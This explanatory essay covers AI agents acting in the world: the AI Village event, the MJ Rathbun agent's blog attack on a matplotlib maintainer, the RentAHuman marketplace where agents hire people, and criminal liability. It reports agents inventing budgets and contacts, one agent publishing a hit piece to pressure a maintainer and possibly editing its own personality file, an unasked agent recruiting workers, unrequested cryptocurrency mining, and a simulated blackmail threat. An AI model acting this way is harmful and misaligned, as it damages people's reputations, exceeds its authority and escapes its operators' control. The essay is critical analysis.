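The organisation AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several agents have their own computers, internet access and a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025, after the agents had raised $2,000 for charity, the organisers let them choose their next goal. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was rather unambitious for such advanced models, and the agents added an event for 100 people, an idea someone had suggested on Twitter. An organiser then wrote the final wording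 and asked whether the agents wanted any changes.

The agents were poor at organising. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, worked from a budget it had invented. The organisers eventually told them to stop looking and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. The agents then spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had also invented, even though several people told them it did not exist. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary written by an AI model, adds that visitors to the chat had to teach the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory.

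Still, the agents wrote the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, and publicised the event. Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked on Twitter for someone to run it in person, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. Twenty-three people came on 18 June. Schiavo read the story aloud, the audience voted on what should happen next, and Claude Opus 4 corrected the text during the performance. People probably took part largely because an event organised by AI was a novelty.

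A later goal for the agents was to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They picked one in New York and one in San Francisco, but the first clean-up they could document was in Philadelphia. AI Digest reports that someone had read the agents' articles and spontaneously cleaned a park there.

Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the Village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment, and notes that every few weeks the agents can choose individual goals. These are borderline cases of an agent having ends of its own, because the operator decides that the agent should choose and can see the choice. The agents stopped looking for a venue when the organisers told them to. Their persistence over the contact list came from a factual mistake that they shared and had saved in their memories.

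### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The project required a human to be involved in contributions, and the maintainers had set this job aside for beginners. Willison's *12th February 2026* (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents were not welcome.

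Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The pressure did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement varied too much from machine to machine to be worth having. The agent published an apology and kept offering code to other projects.

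The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack.

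MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating agents. Each agent has a plain-English file, called its "soul", that describes its personality. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a programming god and included instructions not to stand down, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and not to be nasty. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

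Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. With a reader's help, he reconstructed the agent's public activity, which ran day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. The agent also published long posts faster than a person could have researched them.

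This is good evidence that software wrote the posts, but the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point in those 59 hours. Nobody has independently checked the operator's account or the soul file. Such stories also called for scepticism at the time, because 404 Media had found a lot of obviously human activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents. Shambaugh's percentages are his own judgement, and although he was well informed, he was also the target.

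Even if he is right, the agent was probably pursuing an end that its operator had given it, which was to contribute code, but nobody seems to have asked it to do so by attacking a maintainer. The model may also have simply been writing what an indignant "programming god" would write, rather than trying to get its code accepted. Researchers could test this by giving the same model and soul file to an agent in a copy of the coding site with an invented maintainer. If the agent attacked only when complaints could reverse a decision, the attack would be a means of getting code accepted. If it attacked regardless, the personality in the file would be the more likely cause. They would first have to establish which model wrote the post, because the operator had been switching between several.

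### A marketplace where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. Excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, the median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid under $10.

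Many tasks had places for more than one worker, and there were 12,049 places in all, but few were filled. The paper gives 295 filled places, or 2.4 per cent, in one passage and a rate of 0.8 per cent in another. It also gives two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000, both far higher than the number of places filled.

Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters often get free work this way. One application can't show how common that is, and some requesters may have closed tasks they no longer needed.

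RentAHuman gives accounts a different identifier depending on how they log in, so the researchers could tell how each task had reached the site. They found that 99 tasks (32.7 per cent) came through the two programmatic channels, which let software post tasks without using the website.

| How the task was posted | Tasks | Share | Who might really have posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the website | 204 | 67.3% | A person, or an agent operating a browser |
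| With a key issued for use by software | 52 | 17.2% | An agent, or a person running a simple script |
| Through a direct connection for AI programs | 47 | 15.5% | An agent acting alone, or one that a person had just told what to post |

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation in the programmatic posts. The median gap between posts was 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Some posts asked for results to be sent to an address that always refers to the computer using it. A program on the requester's machine might use such an address, but a worker who tried it would not have reached the requester.

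This evidence suggests that software posted the tasks, but it doesn't show who decided they needed doing. A man who wants the opening hours of twenty libraries could tell an agent to hire someone to ring each one, which would produce twenty similar posts within a few minutes. A script with no AI could produce the same posts. In Zhu and Cai's terms, the channel is part of the harness and reveals little about who delegated the goal. The 32.7 per cent figure is therefore a minimum for posting by software, as the researchers say, but not for posting by autonomous agents.

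The share also fell, from what must have been nearly 40 per cent in the first five days to 24.3 per cent afterwards. Some of the early posts may have come from people trying out something new.

Workers had less information than the researchers did, and could not tell whether a person or a machine was hiring when they decided whether to accept a task. The site labelled the requester as "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including those posted through programmatic channels. Requesters could also change their display names, and one account used three, including "Claude" and "User".

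Some tasks were abusive. Two researchers independently classified them and found account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, fake social media engagement, attempts to get round login checks, and abuse of referral schemes. These categories add up to about 35 tasks, but the paper reports 51 abusive tasks in its test of a set of simple filters. The filters caught all 51 and wrongly flagged one other task. This result probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same tasks they used in the test.

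The abuse is not evidence that agents had bad aims of their own. Some of it came through the website. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier studies which found that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people, were abusive.

### Requests that sound like an agent's own

One agent on RentAHuman offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." The advert drew 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think the agent probably wrote it itself, because it was very detailed and the account made posts in quick succession. But the details included the positions of screws and holes for a camera, which suggests somebody already had the electronics and wanted a case for them. An agent helping with a hobby project could easily have written the request in the first person.

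Another agent asked for someone to bring a cold drink to the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe this as a physical errand with no apparent human review. However, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the advert, which begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". David was presumably going to meet the person at the door, so he must have known something about the errand.

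A third account, "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a program for writing code. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the developer using the program may not have known about the posts. If so, an agent tried to recruit people without being asked to, but it did so to finish work someone had given it. Someone must also have connected it to the marketplace beforehand.

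Krook mentions a case that looks more like an unrequested end. An agent that researchers at Alibaba were training began to mine cryptocurrency, and they wrote that this was neither requested in the task prompts nor needed for the task. The agent used computers and did not recruit anyone. Krook also cites an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system put pressure on a person by threatening to reveal a user's affair, but the user was fictional and the setting was simulated.

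### Who answers for a crime split among hired workers

Krook examines, mainly under English law, who would be guilty if an AI agent planned a burglary and hired one person to rent a van, another to photograph a street and a third to collect a parcel. Each errand would be legal, and none of the three would need to know about the others.

Someone who carries out a criminal act without knowing what they are doing is an "innocent agent", and the law has long treated whoever used them as the perpetrator. In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder but did not convict her. Likewise, a user who had ordered the burglary would be guilty, but hired workers who knew nothing of it would not. A worker who suspected the truth and chose not to ask might be guilty too.

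A chatbot can also contribute to a crime by encouraging someone who already plans to commit it. In 2021 a man told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that his purpose was "very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted, and a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

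Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when the agent comes up with the crime itself. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it. The user did not intend a crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. If the workers did not understand the scheme either, there may be nobody to convict.

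Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable, which gives twenty answers. One is a clear yes, for the user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Those nine overstate the gap in liability, because five of them concern the agent, which present law could not convict in any scenario. It may also be right that someone who meant no harm and took reasonable care is not liable.

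Krook proposes closing the gap partly with strict liability, under which a person can be guilty without intending harm or being careless. It would apply to users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and to developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. Deliberately bypassing an AI system's safeguards would also become an offence. Krook rejects punishing the agents, because a user could start another one.

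One model for the rule on users is the English law on dangerous animals, which makes keepers liable for harm if they knew the animal was dangerous. If a similar rule covered attacks on people's reputations, MJ Rathbun's operator might have escaped liability for the first post. If the agent had published a second one during the six days it kept running, that would have been much harder to excuse.

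Strict liability for workers is harder to defend. Almost every requester on RentAHuman was labelled as human, so workers had no reason to take the precautions that an AI employer might call for. Krook also expects that when the user is anonymous, the police will be tempted to pursue the worker because they can identify no one else. Mehta and Deshkumar would put more of the burden on the marketplace. They want it to label requesters accurately, warn workers about risky kinds of task and require a person to approve such tasks before anyone can accept them.
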